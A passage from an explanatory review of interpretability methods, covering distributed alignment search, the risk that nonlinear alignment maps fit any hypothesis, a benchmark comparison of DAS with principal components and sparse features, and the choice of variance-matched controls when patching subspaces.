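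Grant and colleagues propose training DAS with a penalty on patched states that lie far from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. A version that penalizes departures only along the directions that matter for the task also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tests. They call the method a first step. Even when a patched state is close to natural ones, a small change along a sensitive dormant direction can have a large effect.

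### Alignment maps that fit any hypothesis

DAS normally looks for flat subspaces, which a rotation or another linear map can pick out. Some information may have a curved arrangement that no linear map can isolate, so finding it would require a nonlinear map. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

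Two of the assumptions are that different inputs lead to different hidden states and that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state. A sufficiently flexible map can then treat each state as an entry in a lookup table. It assigns each state whatever value the hypothesis needs and, after the exchange, returns a state that leads to the required answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

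In experiments with Pythia models, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name task in networks with random weights. They also worked for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map needed may provide information that accuracy alone does not.

Sutter and colleagues say that allowing only linear maps avoids the problem. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which the experiment can't test. It also doesn't prevent dormant pathways, since the directions in GPT-2's feed-forward layer were linear. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check for both linear and nonlinear maps.

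### Learned subspaces compared with ready-made directions

Training a subspace for one variable takes a lot of compute and requires a hypothesis. Principal components and sparse autoencoder features require neither a hypothesis nor separate training for each variable, so they would be more convenient if they worked as well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on several tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

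For multiple-choice questions, one hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another, and the two questions use different letters. Replacing the position in the first question with the position from the second should make the model give the second letter listed in the first question. Replacing the answer letter instead should make it give the letter of the right answer in the second question. Replacing the whole state can't separate these two variables.

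DAS trains the directions themselves, while for the ready-made features a trained mask only selects which ones to exchange. The table gives interchange accuracy in per cent for four of the tests, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Single coordinates | Principal components | Sparse features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
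| Answer position in science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer position in simple questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best in most tests, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis. Neither principal components nor sparse features generally improved on the model's ordinary coordinates, which is a more informative result. Having only about 100 examples may have hurt the principal components' results on the simple questions.

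None of the methods found a clear variable for the carried digit. In Gemma-2, all the results were at chance. The models may not add numbers by carrying a digit, or they may store the digit in a form these methods can't isolate.

The benchmark measures how well a method can change the model's answer in the predicted way. It uses fixed input pairs and a private test set, which addresses the complaint about training and testing on the same facts. But a method could also score well by activating a dormant pathway, so a high score doesn't replace the additional checks.

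### Restoring, removing and transferring a subspace

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine several interventions. They gave Llama-3.1 70B up to 48 examples, each a description followed by the word it describes, and then a new description. With 24 examples, the model named the right object 88% of the time.

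For each layer, they found the principal components that account for 95% of the variance across objects at the last token. The subspaces changed rapidly from layer to layer until about layer 40, then stayed similar. They then looked for directions in the middle and late layers along which the states of different layers agree after a linear map, and called the resulting subspace a conceptual subspace.

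To test restoration, they corrupted either the examples or the final description, then copied in only the subspace part from the intact prompt. With 24 examples, copying at about layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were wrong and 88% when the words were wrong. When the final description was corrupted, copying recovered 98% at layer 42 and 82% at layer 78. So the corrupted examples had most of their effect by the middle of the model, while the information about the new object remained in the subspace almost to the end.

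The model performed nearly as well with only the subspace kept, except in the last layers. Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers made the right word less than 37% as likely as before (a drop of more than 1 in log-probability). Performance didn't collapse, so the rest of the state must contain much of the same information, or later layers can recover it.

For the transfer test, they took the difference between two objects' states with one set of examples, applied a rotation learned from other objects to fit it to a second set, and added the result to a state from the second set. At layer 44, this changed the log-odds between the two words by 17, almost as much as adding a difference taken from the second set itself. Transfer is the most specific of these results because it tests a prediction about which word should replace which in a new context.

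Xu and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers construct the subspace and later layers use it. The attention heads partly fit this conclusion. The heads that mattered when the examples were corrupted were mostly in layers 17–40, and those that mattered for the new description extended into later layers.

### Controls with the same variance

The main control in that study was a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. It performed much worse, but it also contains much less of the state. The conceptual subspace comes from high-variance directions, so restoring it may restore most of the difference between the two states, including almost any important information.

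The expected squared length of a patch between two independent states is twice the variance inside the patched subspace. If a proposed subspace holds 80% of the variance and a random one holds 2%, patching the proposed subspace moves the state about 6.3 (√40) times as far as patching the random one.

A preliminary experiment on Gemma-2 2B, described in a 2026 forum post, shows how much the choice of control can matter. The experiment fitted slow directions in layer 12, along which a state's value stays similar over a long stretch of text. Values along the slowest tenth of these directions persisted for at least 17 tokens, compared with one token for random directions and single principal components.

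The experimenter then deleted the slow directions from the recorded states and measured how much persistence remained along other slow directions, fitted on separate documents. Almost none remained. Deleting 256 random directions had hardly any effect, but deleting the same number of leading principal components removed as much persistence as deleting the slow directions did. The comparison with random directions is therefore not enough to show that the slow directions have a special role in persistence.

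The two sets of directions partly overlapped. The leading 256 principal components contained about 52% of the squared length of the 31 main slow directions, compared with 11% expected by chance. A slow direction can combine many principal components that each change quickly, so deleting those components also removes the slow direction.

The deletion therefore doesn't show that persistence depends only on the slow directions. In a different measurement, however, random mixtures of the 31 slow directions typically kept their values for 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for mixtures of the first 31 principal components. The deletion experiment measured only recorded states, so it did not test whether deletion changes the model's predictions.

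A similar control for the conceptual subspace would patch the same number of leading principal components at each layer. If they restored the answer equally well, agreement between layers would identify the important directions no better than variance alone. A separate subspace with the same variance doesn't always exist, because a subspace that holds 80% of the variance leaves only 20% for the directions at right angles to it. In that case, researchers can make the changes equal in length, as in the experiments on the unembedding, or test smaller parts of the subspace against each other.

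### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Keeping only a subspace of a network's representations produces a simplified model, which may work on one set of inputs but not on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the networks with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared the simplified versions with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

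The simplified models matched the originals more closely on inputs like those in training than on tests that required systematic generalisation. In some cases, the original generalised and the simplified model failed. In others, the simplified model generalised better, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original.

The loss of low-variance directions could explain some of these failures. If the original model uses a direction only for deeply nested brackets, which are rare in the training text, PCA may discard it with almost no effect on predictions for familiar inputs.

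The isolation result in Llama-3.1 70B has the same limitation, because the researchers tested the subspace on the same kind of prompt they used to derive it. A stricter test would be to find the subspace on one task, such as naming objects, and keep only that subspace while the model does another, such as naming capitals. The size of the drop in performance would show how far the simplified model can stand in for the original.
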